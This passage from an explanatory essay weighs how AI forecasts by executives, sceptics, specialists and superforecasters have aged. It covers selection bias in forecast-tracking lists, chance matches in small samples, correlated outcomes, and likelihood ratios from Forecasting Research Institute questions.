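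Other assessments rate the leaders' forecasts much lower. By early September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the eleven forecasts it tracks, and only the one about the mathematics Olympiad had come true. Company heads made three of the four failed forecasts, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 12 people whose forecasts from the past decade failed, and 11 of them expected too much of AI. The exception is Brooks, who predicted that by 2020 the popular press would report the end of the deep learning era.

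These lists and Todd's review measure different things. Suppose an executive says that something will happen in six months, a sceptic says that it is a long way off, and it happens after a year. The executive was much closer, but only the executive can appear on the lists, because the sceptic gave no deadline to miss. The lists also cannot show how often company leaders are right, because AI Forecast Ledger chooses what it calls the loudest predictions and Keenable includes only failures.

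Sceptics such as LeCun and worriers such as Bengio had interests too. Brooks sells robots, so he had a reason to exaggerate, yet his forecasts about robots were among the most sober and accurate in the table. An interest is a good reason to check someone's argument, but in these cases it would have been a poor guide to who was right.

### How much these patterns can bear

The table has 17 rows, and several people appear twice. With so few cases, some feature will often match the results by luck. Suppose four of eight claims aged well, and four of the eight speakers share a feature that is unrelated to how their claims aged. There is a 2 in 70 chance that those four are exactly the speakers whose claims aged well, or exactly the ones whose claims aged badly. Someone who tests ten unrelated features of this kind has about a 25% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

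The outcomes are also connected, because nearly every verdict about language, mathematics and agents depends on the success of large neural networks trained on text. If that method had stalled in 2019, Ng, Brooks and Jordan would look prudent and Legg would look naive. If the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's four AI questions were independent, they would favour the specialists' probabilities over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65, the product of the four ratios in the table. If all four reflect one surprise, the factor is only between two and four.

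Hindsight affects which features we credit for good judgments, as well as which judgments we call good. "Trust the trend in computing power" seems an obvious lesson now, but a reader in 2015 would have had to pick that trend from among many, including the ones car executives were following. A fair test needs forecasts recorded before anyone knew the answer. In one such test, the Forecasting Research Institute will check in 2030 whether Nick Bostrom says that human-level AI exists. In 2022 the specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If Bostrom says yes, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one. If he says no, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, because both groups thought that answer very likely.
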